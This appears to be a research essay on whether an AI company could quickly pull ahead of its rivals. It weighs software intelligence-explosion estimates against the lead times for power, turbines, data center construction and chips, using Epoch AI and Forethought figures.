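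Anthropic raised much of this money ahead of its revenue, so it did not have to wait for sales to catch up, but the deliveries still come in stages. The TPU funding is split into about 16 releases over a little more than a year, averaging about $2.2 billion and just over 60 MW each. The lenders should have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. The stages exist to protect the lenders, so they don't prove that the suppliers could go no faster. But the schedule runs well into 2027 even though Anthropic was promised the whole sum.

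### When everyone hurries

The main objection to the second view is that a method that works for one buyer may fail once all of them adopt it, because they then compete for the same turbines, sites and electricians. The turbine market supports this. xAI had few competitors for mobile generators in mid-2024. OpenAI's Abilene site followed with its own turbines about a year later (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI follows Elon Musk's lead*), and manufacturers were soon offering new customers delivery dates between 2028 and 2030. xAI alone accounted for two-thirds of Solaris's 1.7 GW order book. xAI also seems to have run short of workers. By April 2026 it had stopped building a water recycling plant for Colossus and moved the crews to other sites.

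Defenders of this view can reply that only one company needs to expand quickly for a sudden lead to occur. A turbine shortage hurts companies that come late, which makes the company that already has turbines harder to catch. This reply is reasonable if one company moves first and the others hesitate. xAI's competitors did hesitate for about a year, but xAI didn't use that time to overtake them in AI. It has since leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

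The reply is also weaker for larger buyers. Colossus 1 opened with 130 MW, while Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 GW in 2026. To double that capacity in 122 days, Anthropic would need about 27 such projects at once, each with an empty factory, a stock of chips and a fleet of generators. Together they would need twice the power in Solaris's order book. A company of that size would run into the shortage even if no rival copied it.

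Companies can also spend money to make scarce parts themselves, though so far this looks slow. Musk confirmed in August 2026 that SpaceX would cast its own turbine blades in Texas, and said this could bring turbines online up to 18 months sooner. The specialized foundries that make these blades have no free capacity until 2029 or 2030, according to Mint's *SpaceX to set up Turbine Blade Foundry in Texas*. But a new foundry may take at least four years to set up, and the vacuum furnaces alone take more than two years to arrive, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in iDNES.cz's *Musk chce vstoupit do plynové energetiky. SpaceX má vyrábět díly pro turbíny*. A SemiAnalysis analyst quoted there expects a new line to scrap more than half its blades for a long time. SpaceX might do better because it has made similar castings for its rocket engines. If setup takes four years, its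 first blades would come in 2030, by which time the existing foundries expect to have free capacity again.

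## The view that AI research removes the need to wait

The third view is that a company with good enough AI could pull ahead without waiting for turbines or foundries, by having its AI systems keep improving their own software.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. But they think AI has not yet raised research productivity enough for an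 intelligence explosion to sustain itself.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, has set out the view in most detail. Its paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. It measures the possible gains in "effective compute", the amount of extra hardware that would bring the same improvement.

| Loop | What AI improves | Delay before running systems benefit | Possible gain |
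|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training algorithms, data and ways of using a trained model | About 3 months to train a new model, less to improve an existing one | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | The number of chips, using robots that build and run factories | Years | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

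Only the software loop avoids waiting for either chip manufacturing or construction, because a company can copy new software onto chips it has already installed. A better chip design has to be manufactured in a fab, and adding more chips also requires buildings and power. Forethought also expects AI to automate software research first, because AI companies know their own work well and can generate the data to automate it. Much chipmaking knowledge passes between specialists at other companies, and testing an idea in chipmaking often requires a physical experiment.

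The software loop still has its own lead time. Forethought estimated that training a leading model took three months in 2025. If training runs reach nine months around 2027, as Epoch AI projects, a company that retrains from scratch will wait longer for each improvement. It could choose shorter runs or improve its existing model, which can take only days.

Estimates of the possible software gains are very rough. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will need 10^29 calculations to train, compared with about 10^24 for a person's learning. That leaves room for a 100,000-fold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Forethought then allows for another ten-million-fold improvement beyond the brain's efficiency, so the total depends mostly on a guess about how far beyond the brain software could go. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives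 100,000-fold as the possible range for a software explosion that starts with GPT-6, and adds that diminishing returns could end it sooner. Even a 100,000-fold gain would equal 12 years of growth in the world's hardware at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year.

### When the software loop accelerates

Better software speeds up research, but research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The returns to research effort, or *r*, measure this balance as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. The feedback loop between software and research accelerates if *r* is above 1.

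To see why, suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that software twice as good does twice as much research a month. Doubling the cumulative total from 100 units of research to 200 takes 100 new units. Doubling it again to 400 takes 200, so each doubling needs twice as much work as the last. If software has more than doubled in the meantime, the AI systems will finish the larger job in less time than the smaller one took:

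time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2 ÷ 2^*r*

The table below applies this to two values of *r*, with the first doubling of research arbitrarily set at 12 months in both cases.

| Doubling of cumulative research | Months taken if *r* = 1.2 | Software quality afterward | Months taken if *r* = 0.8 | Software quality afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 2.3× | 12.0 | 1.7× |
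| 2 | 10.4 | 5.3× | 13.8 | 3.0× |
| 3 | 9.1 | 12× | 15.8 | 5.3× |
| 4 | 7.9 | 28× | 18.2 | 9.2× |

If *r* is 1.2, software is 28 times better after about 40 months, compared with about five times better if *r* is 0.8. The difference is small in the first year, so it would be hard to tell early on which value applied to a company.

Chan and colleagues start from a faster pace and assume that AI does all the research, without being held back by chips or data. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, and in their model, which uses an *r* of about 1.4, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. But the third doubling would take only 2.6 months, less than a typical training run, so from then on most gains would have to come from shorter runs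 or from improving models without retraining them. If the series continued, training efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible and that such models break down in the limit.

None of these numbers include the jump in research when AI systems first take over from people, which Forethought expects whatever the value of *r*. Even with *r* below 1, a company could therefore gain a sudden lead if its research workforce grew many times larger before its rivals' did, although its progress would then slow down. The chips a company already owned would also affect how fast it progressed, since with equally good software, a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

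### Estimates of the returns

To estimate *r*, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses annual growth of 2.51-fold in efficiency and 2.36-fold in the staff of AI labs:

*r* = ln(2.51) ÷ ln(2.36) ≈ 1.07

He compares this with earlier estimates, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and another by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess. Anson Ho, who co-wrote Epoch AI's forecast of a hardware slowdown, worked with Parker Whitfill on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

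| Estimate by | Data | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | Not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models and computer vision | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

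Only Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant field, but the estimate probably has a problem that Chan and colleagues describe. Companies were buying far more chips while the software improved, so some gains that researchers credit to software may have depended on the extra hardware. If so, *r* would be lower with a fixed number of chips. Ho and Whitfill also measure research input by counting people who published papers in a field, which could make the estimate too high or too low. The true *r* might also be higher because most estimates leave out improvements to models after their main training and the possibility that a brilliant AI researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

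Tadepalli's own figure combines four measures of efficiency growth that differ widely. The cost of running publicly available models at a fixed score on a science test fell 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. At the other extreme, a study that retrained old models found that improvements useful at any scale raised efficiency by only about 9 percent a year. Nearly all the other gains it measured depended on training larger models. Used alone, the running-cost figure would give an *r* of 1.36 and the retraining figure an *r* of 0.10. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the loop accelerates, more than knowing everything else in his model would.

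Tadepalli also disputes that one number can settle the question. In the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, so he separates how efficiently AI does research tasks from how many of those tasks it can do. If AI gets more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the work left to people limits overall progress. If it can do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the same chips have to be spread across more work.

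Efficiency and the range of tasks each have their own *r*, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates an *r* of 3.45 for the range of tasks, based on how quickly the length of task that AI can complete has grown. This is much higher than his figure for efficiency, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. Both values exceed 1 in 49 percent of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion.

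That is close to the roughly 50 percent chance of acceleration in Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*. The agreement is weak support because both estimates rely on much of the same historical evidence. Tadepalli also does not account for the chips that experiments need. When Forethought included that constraint, it gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could bring a 100,000-fold gain in under a year.

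### The 2010 argument about waiting hardware

An older version of this view assumed that hardware would be plentiful. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a common forecast that cheap processors as powerful as the human brain would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. Critics had replied that having powerful hardware doesn't mean knowing how to write the software. In his summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a similar gain in machine intelligence. AI might need rare insights and experiments that must be done in sequence, in which case 10,000 people could not do in one year what 1,000 do in ten.

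Shulman and Sandberg then argued that if the software came early, the first human-level AI would need about as much hardware as its developers could afford. They would have little left for extra copies, and progress from then on could go only as fast as hardware grew. If the software came late, hardware would already be much better than necessary, so the developers could run many copies at once, or very fast ones, and progress could be sudden. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". Salamon (2011) likewise wrote that if software is what holds AI back, there may be enough hardware to run AI at far more than human speed by the time the software is ready.

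The chip shortage of 2026 looks more like the early case, where a software breakthrough comes before hardware is plentiful, since nobody has a large stock of idle chips. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, a breakthrough now should bring fairly gradual progress.

Chips are scarce because customers want the AI that already exists. The same chips could run many AI researchers if a company had software good enough to do the work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that a model produces about 500,000 in a researcher's working day, which implies 20 million AI researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and assume that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models. If it needed a hundred times as much, OpenAI could still run 200,000, while leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

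The 2010 argument still applies despite the shortage, though in a changed form. Shulman and Sandberg expected the first human-level AI to use up its developers' hardware, but a model that takes a vast number of chips to train can run on far fewer. The surplus chips are already in use serving customers, so a company would have to divert them to research.

### AI-designed chips

Forethought gives the chip technology loop a 65 percent chance of accelerating by itself, compared with 50 percent for software. It reports that each doubling of research input in computer hardware has historically produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. The figure would be lower for design work alone, since the historical inputs also include physical equipment. Forethought estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold with current kinds of technology. Reaching a million-fold gain would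 require chips that approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computation can use.

AI already helps with chip design, and it might one day shorten the work from years to weeks. The designer would still have to send the final layout to the fab (tape-out), and the fab would have to make masks before it could print wafers. The new chips would then need packaging. Forethought says that fabs can often start making a new design without delay. Improvements to ASML's lithography machines take longer to affect chip production, because ASML has to build each machine and the fab has to install it first.

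A better design also does nothing for chips already running. Suppose AI finds a design that doubles the speed of every new chip, and the first ones start work nine months later. World compute would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year. After one year, total compute would be only 21 percent higher than without the new design, because most chips in use would still have the old one. After two years, it would be 70 percent higher. That is a large gain, but rivals would have plenty of time to anticipate it.

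A company could avoid the wait for electricity and buildings by replacing the old chips at a site with new ones that do twice as much work per watt. It would still need wafers and memory to make the replacements. It would also need to keep the design to itself, because a better Nvidia chip helps every Nvidia customer. Google is better placed than most, since it designs its own TPUs, though it too depends on outside factories. Forethought therefore expects this loop to spread power more widely than the software loop would, among chipmakers and the countries where they work.

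### Automated construction

AI could help on building sites before robots can take over. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, then fully automated robot factories, and eventually machines that build at a microscopic scale. Good instructions from AI might ease the shortage of skilled labor that Anthropic's Tom Brown complained about, but they would not get a turbine delivered any sooner if the foundry that casts its blades has no free capacity.

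Robots could help with more of the work, but somebody has to build them first. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that each robot needs components and a factory, so production would take time to catch up even if robots became much more capable overnight. Robots therefore have lead times too, and the first large batch would have to come from factories that people built in the ordinary way.

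Once robots can build more robots, growth could become very fast. Forethought gives the chip production loop an 80 percent chance of accelerating by itself, because twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. Estimates of the speed vary widely. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses government data on what each industry buys from the others, and finds that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year. Forethought thinks the amount of physical labor might eventually double in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also discuss weekly doublings and the limits natural resources would set. Forethought cites fruit flies, which can double their numbers, brains included, in days, as evidence that such speeds are physically possible. It concedes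 that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that a general-purpose chip may take longer to make.

The yearly estimate is better supported than the weekly one because it starts from what existing industries consume. Doubling every year is also slower than the current growth of AI hardware, whose total computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and so doubles about every nine months. As Josh You of Epoch AI suggested, an economy that doubled every year would help AI companies keep growing once they use most of the world's chips. But it would not give one of them a sudden burst of hardware. The first doubling would probably take longer than a year, since only a small part of today's economy makes machines.

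*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both software and the wider economy. In its simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. That would be extremely fast for an economy, but six years is longer than it takes to build a chip factory.

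Defenders of the third view reply that a large enough gain in software could shorten the hardware delays. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI finds much quicker ways to make chips and build factories. In another, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and further progress has to wait for hardware. Forethought also describes a case in which neither software nor better chip designs are enough to accelerate progress. AI would then advance at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until automated factories had multiplied.

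## How long power and buildings take

All three views depend on how long it takes to build a data center and supply it with electricity. By late 2026 several sites of about a gigawatt were running, so builders' plans can be compared with what happened. The best record of construction comes from Epoch AI, which tracks the largest sites by satellite. Utilities and turbine makers report their backlogs, which are the evidence on power.

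### How Epoch AI dates a site

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company announcements to look for three dates at each campus: when land clearing or construction starts, when the campus first operates, and when total facility power reaches 1 GW. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days unless clouds block the view, but high-resolution images are sporadic, so work may have started somewhat before the first image that shows it.

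First operation is harder to date because satellite images don't show whether servers are running. Unless documents give a better date, Epoch AI adds 150 days to the date the roof was completed. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, it waits for evidence of both. A building fitted out in 90 days can therefore get the same date as one that took 150, so if urgent builders are faster, as the second view holds, the recorded dates may not show all of that speed.

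Power estimates often come from the cooling equipment, which is visible from above. The same chillers can remove between half and twice as much heat as Epoch AI's model assumes, depending on fan speed. In the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80 percent of its estimates for computing equipment within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 1,000 MW could easily have 750 MW or 1,350 MW.

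### Build times at the largest sites

In November 2025, Epoch AI reported that the sites it tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW. The closest sites were still months away from 1 GW, so the range was partly based on forecasts. Epoch AI expected five of the sites to pass 1 GW in 2026.

The table compares those forecasts with the situation a year later. The dates for the first chips come from Epoch AI's June 2026 timeline, and the power figures come from its site database, as updated in November. The last column shows the power of the computing equipment multiplied by 1.2 to 1.4 to allow for cooling and other overheads.

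| Site | First chips running | Forecast date for 1 GW | Computing equipment, November 2026 | Whole facility, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | October 2025 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.5–1.7 GW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | June 2025 | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.2–1.5 GW |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | September 2025 | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.0–1.2 GW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | October 2025 | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.8–0.9 GW |
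| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | October 2025 | March 2026 | 636 MW | 0.8–0.9 GW |

Most of the five data centers seem to have been late, by months rather than years. If its power rose in step with its compute, New Carlisle probably passed 1 GW in March 2026. Colossus 2 probably passed it around July, and Abilene between late May and early November. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta still appear to be below 1 GW, but both are close enough that ordinary estimating error could explain the gap, and Epoch AI had called Fairwater Atlanta a borderline case. Epoch AI may also have lowered some of its estimates since 2025, which would look like a delay.

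Abilene has the clearest history. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) dates the start of construction to the second quarter of 2024. The first building was running by late September 2025, 15 to 18 months later. All eight seem to have been running by early November 2026, after about two and a half years, compared with the two years Crusoe had planned. Even these dates are uncertain. In November 2025 Epoch AI thought two buildings were probably running by late September, but its later timeline shows only one running by then, with the second following in December.

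xAI projected 12 months to the first gigawatt at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's timeline implies about 16 months from the purchase of the warehouse. The estimate of 700 MW of computing equipment by the end of March 2026, which includes the building next door, would make it 13 or 14. Both are much faster than Abilene, though Crusoe had no warehouse to start from.

OpenAI's next five large sites, of 1.2 to 2.2 GW each, broke ground between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI expects all five to be complete in the fourth quarter of 2028, about three years after they started. Three are planned to generate power on site and two to use the grid, so the shared completion date suggests that it is mostly OpenAI's target. Parts of these sites should open much sooner. At Shackelford County in Texas, the developer promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, and Epoch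 AI's June timeline shows chips running there at the start of 2027, less than a year and a half after construction began.

First phases have stayed closer to schedule than whole campuses. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin started its first phase in April 2026, one month later than Epoch AI had forecast. Epoch AI had expected the whole site by September 2027 and now expects it in the second quarter of 2028.

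All of these build times start when crews break ground. By then the builder already has land, permits and usually some agreement about power. Getting the power can take longer than constructing the building.

### The record for the largest site

Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for AI data center power had doubled every ten months over about the same period. Computing capacity has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, and the remaining factor of 1.4 a year comes from chips that do more work per watt. Power used to grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs of leading machines had doubled every 13 months up to mid-2025.

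That is fast growth for something with multi-year lead times, but the companies took turns setting the record. From June 2025 to May 2026 the compute record changed hands six times among Amazon's New Carlisle, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus, and none held it for four months at a stretch. In November 2026 Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100e, 45 percent more than Abilene, the second-largest site. If the world's stock of compute has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the largest site holds only 3 or 4 percent of it. A company that opens a record-breaking site therefore gains little lead over rivals that own several slightly smaller ones.

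Site rankings can make construction look faster than it is. In early November, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle, and later that month its database listed the site at 1,246 MW. The increase more likely reflects new evidence that arrived all at once, since xAI almost certainly didn't install 300 MW of equipment in under three weeks.

The sites under construction in mid-2026 pointed to slower growth ahead. Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion would set a record of 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. If the record instead kept doubling every seven months, it would grow from 1.475 million to 5.9 million in the 14 months before then. This only weakly supports the view that lead times will slow every company down, because a builder as quick as xAI could still start a site in 2027 that was missing from projections made in 2026.

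China is further behind when single sites are compared. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, roughly what the largest American data center had in the summer of 2024.

### Getting a grid connection

A company that wants power from the public network has to go through four steps.

1. **Application.** The developer tells the utility where the site is, how much power it wants and when, usually with a fee or deposit.
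2. **Studies.** Engineers model the network with the new load added, at peak demand and with a line or power plant out of action, to find out what would overload.
3. **Upgrades.** The utility plans new lines and substations, seeks approval from regulators, orders transformers and switchgear, and builds.
4. **Energization.** The utility tests the connection and switches it on, often releasing the promised power in stages.

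Upgrades can easily take the longest, because the equipment has its own lead times. The usual measure is "time to power", which runs from the first request to when the utility can deliver the contracted megawatts. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an American average of four years from the property firm JLL. The average was 12 to 18 months in 2022. In Northern Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, the average wait for a 100 MW connection is seven years.

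The shell of a data center takes only 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets, so a builder who applies for power and breaks ground on the same day could wait two years or more for power after the shell is finished. Lovely advises contractors to get a signed commitment and a delivery date from the utility before they go far with the design.

The time it takes to get power also varies widely around the average. xAI got its 150 MW in Memphis in under a year. A company in a hurry would look for places like Memphis and avoid Virginia. But it would need many such sites, since 150 MW is a small part of what a leading lab now uses.

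#### Speculative requests

Much of the demand that utilities have to study will never exist. A developer that wants one data center can apply in several places and keep whichever site gets power first, and a landowner can apply without having a tenant. In April 2026, the queue of large customers at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was about 410 GW, and data centers made up about 73 percent of it, according to Lovely. The data centers' share, about 300 GW, is 15 times the total power capacity of the 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database.

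Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of all proposed data centers above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned power. It concludes that customers will use about a quarter of the planned power. This may be slightly too low, because the calculation leaves out sites that open but fall short of their plans. But a quarter seems far too high for grid requests in Texas, many of which are probably less serious than the proposed projects Uptime Institute counted. A quarter of the Texas requests would be about 75 GW, more than three years of turbine production at GE Vernova, the manufacturer with the most orders.

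Requests for power that nobody will use can still delay a company that is ready to build. Engineers have to study a speculative request like any other, and when the applicant withdraws, they may have to redo the studies for everyone behind it in the queue. Stricter deposits would remove some of these requests, which might shorten the wait even without new power lines.

New power plants also have to wait for a grid connection. At the end of 2025, plants and batteries with a combined capacity of more than 2,060 GW were waiting for one, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by Lovely. A utility with enough power lines for a data center may still lack the generation to supply it.

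### Turbines and transformers

On-site power avoids the grid queue, but the buyer has to find generators. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi are the main makers of the large gas turbines used in power plants, and all three have longer order books than a year ago.

| Maker | Orders waiting, mid-2026 | Yearly output | Delivery for a new buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | About 20 GW of capacity, 30 GW planned for 2030 | 2031 |
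| Siemens Energy | 69 GW of firm orders | 15–16 GW | In about three years |
| Mitsubishi | 32–35 GW | Not given; set to double from the 2024 level | Not given |

Most of these figures come from the companies' results briefings, as reported by Jaffe (2026) in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. Jaffe gives two different totals for Mitsubishi.

GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog grew from 62 GW at the end of September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) to 116 GW nine months later. These figures include slot reservations, for which customers pay to hold a place in the production schedule before placing a firm order. In the quarter to June 2026, the company signed agreements for 20 GW and shipped 3 GW. By July it was taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026).

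The 2031 date is consistent with the company's numbers. If GE Vernova makes 20 GW a year until the end of 2029 and 30 GW a year after that, it will work through 116 GW around the middle of 2031, and its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said that 2031 was more than half booked. But shipments of 3 GW a quarter amount to only 12 GW a year, so the company has to raise them considerably to keep to this schedule. In October, Strazik expected the company to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant* (2026).

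Siemens Energy has given dates that seem to conflict. In June, its head of investor relations said the company was "booked out" until fiscal 2028 and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). In August, the company said the wait was about three years.

The two statements agree if firm orders fill the factories through fiscal 2028, which ends in September of that year. The next open slots would then be in fiscal 2029, two to three years after August 2026. But Siemens Energy expected firm orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by September 2026, about six years of work at its present output. If the company honors every reservation and output grows only moderately, a new buyer might wait until 2031. Reservations usually turn into firm orders within 6 to 12 months,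 and any buyer who drops out frees a slot. The wait may also depend on turbine size, because the capacity Siemens Energy has added since 2025 is for medium-sized turbines.

Buyers can move up these queues by paying more. S&P Global reports that customers are paying a premium for faster delivery, especially for data centers, and that they currently care more about speed than efficiency. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said that many other customers had put off their decisions with so much capacity going to American data centers. A rich AI company could probably get turbines somewhat earlier than the quoted dates, while a utility or factory that can wait would get them later.

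SoftBank, one of OpenAI's partners in Stargate, has committed early to a large order of power equipment. According to an automated news summary, MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026), it has a contract for almost 8 GW of GE Vernova equipment at one site in Ohio and has paid more than half the price, although shipments will not rise much until 2028 and 2029.

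Turbine makers are expanding carefully. An analyst at BNP Paribas told Utility Dive that GE Vernova's move to 30 GW would depend on firm future orders, and Strazik wanted more time before saying when the company would contract for 2032. Mitsubishi's finance chief said that doubling capacity did not mean the company wanted to book twice as many orders right away. Siemens Energy is aiming for revenue growth of 12 to 14 percent a year until 2030 (Käckenhoff and Steitz, 2026, *Siemens Energy beglückt Anleger mit mehr Dividende und Aktienrückkauf*). That is a small fraction of the growth rate of AI compute, and some of the revenue growth will come from higher prices. So far, turbine makers have resembled Edelman and Ho's cautious investors more than AI companies have.

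According to Lovely, most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver a large power transformer, which changes the voltage between a transmission line and a site. A builder can wait for the transformer while the utility does its studies, but only by ordering it before knowing whether the utility will approve the connection.

### Bans and local opposition

Some delays come from local opposition. Epoch AI reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank has cleared land for a Stargate site, has banned future data centers, and that residents have opposed OpenAI's site in Saline Township, Michigan. In October 2026, dpa-AFX reported freezes on building new data centers in parts of the United States where the grid or power supply had reached its limits.

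Neither dispute had stopped Stargate by April 2026. Lordstown is the smallest of the seven sites, with less than 0.3 GW planned, and crews in Michigan were laying foundations. A company that loses one location can usually try another. OpenAI gave up its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW in favor of other locations, and Microsoft soon took over a 900 MW project next door. Moving still takes time, because the company has to secure permits and power again.

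A freeze on new approvals also favors companies that already have permits, because they can keep building while a competitor that was about to apply has to wait. If freezes spread from towns to whole states, they would tend to protect companies that had already started building, and would make it harder for a company to respond to a rival's breakthrough by building more.

Bruch doesn't expect much more resistance after the American midterm elections, according to dpa's *Extremer Gewinnsprung bei Siemens Energy* (2026). He called the debates typical of infrastructure projects. His company sells turbines and grid equipment to data centers, so he has reasons to be optimistic. But he said it was fair to ask whether some sites should generate power in ways that cause noise and pollution. The lawsuit over xAI's turbines in Mississippi concerns much the same question.

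### What a company could add without earlier orders

Suppose a company has signed no contracts beyond its current sites and suddenly wants as much new capacity as it can get. The estimates below are inferred from the build times and queues above and assume the chips arrive on time.

| Time since the decision | Likely addition from its own projects | What the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost nothing | A finished data center with power to spare |
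| 12 months | 0.1–0.3 GW per site | An empty industrial building and rented generators |
| 36 months | 1–2 GW per site | Land with power that someone else has already arranged, or turbines from near the front of the queue |

Three months is shorter than both the 150 days Epoch AI allows for fitting out a finished shell and the 122 days Musk claimed for Colossus 1.

The two Colossus sites are the best guide to what a company could have running 12 months after it starts. Each had its first 100,000 or so chips running within a year of xAI getting the building. A company that started on empty land would have nothing running by then, since even the first building at Abilene took at least 15 months. Mobile generators are now much scarcer than when xAI first rented them. One extra site of 0.3 GW would add less than a tenth to the capacity Anthropic expected to have in 2026.

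A company can build a very large campus in three years, but power is harder to get in that time. The average grid connection takes four years, GE Vernova is selling turbine slots for 2031, and a Siemens Energy turbine would arrive only at the end of the three years. The company would do better to buy projects from developers who joined the grid and turbine queues years ago. It would have to pay them well, and some of that capacity would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

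Companies that ordered ahead can expand suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site grew from 92,000 to 410,000 H100 equivalents between mid-October 2025 and mid-January 2026. Satellite images could show the buildings and chillers before the chips were running, and Epoch AI had published a forecast for the site by early November. Meta's competitors could therefore have anticipated an expansion that might otherwise look like a sudden lead.

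## How long chips and memory take, and who receives them

A company that finds a building and power still needs chips, and in late 2026 suppliers had very few to spare. At the groundbreaking of another TSMC factory in Arizona, chief executive C.C. Wei joked to his customers that he had no more wafers to share, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. Lisa Su, head of the chip designer AMD, joined him on stage a few minutes later and asked for more anyway.

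An AI chip needs processor dies cut from a wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a place on a packaging line. The scarcest of these sets the output:

finished chips = the smallest of (processor dies ÷ dies per chip, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging slots)

Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two processor dies with eight memory stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. If Nvidia had two million dies and six million stacks, it could finish 750,000 chips, and the remaining half a million dies would stay in storage until more memory arrived.

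### Leading-edge wafers

A fab builds a processor one layer at a time. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer, and other machines then etch the wafer or add material. TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel make the rest.

Until 2025, phones and PCs used most of TSMC's 3 nm output ("3 nm" names a manufacturing generation, not a measurement). In 2026, Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main AI chips to 3 nm. Chiam and colleagues attribute the 3 nm shortage to this sudden shift and to TSMC's slowness to increase investment. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025.

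TSMC is building quickly. Wei said on the company's October 15, 2026 results call that it had nearly 25 construction projects under way (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). Crews are installing machines in the second Arizona fab, which should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, somewhat earlier than planned. A 3 nm fab in Japan is due in 2028 (聯合新聞網, *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看*, 2026).

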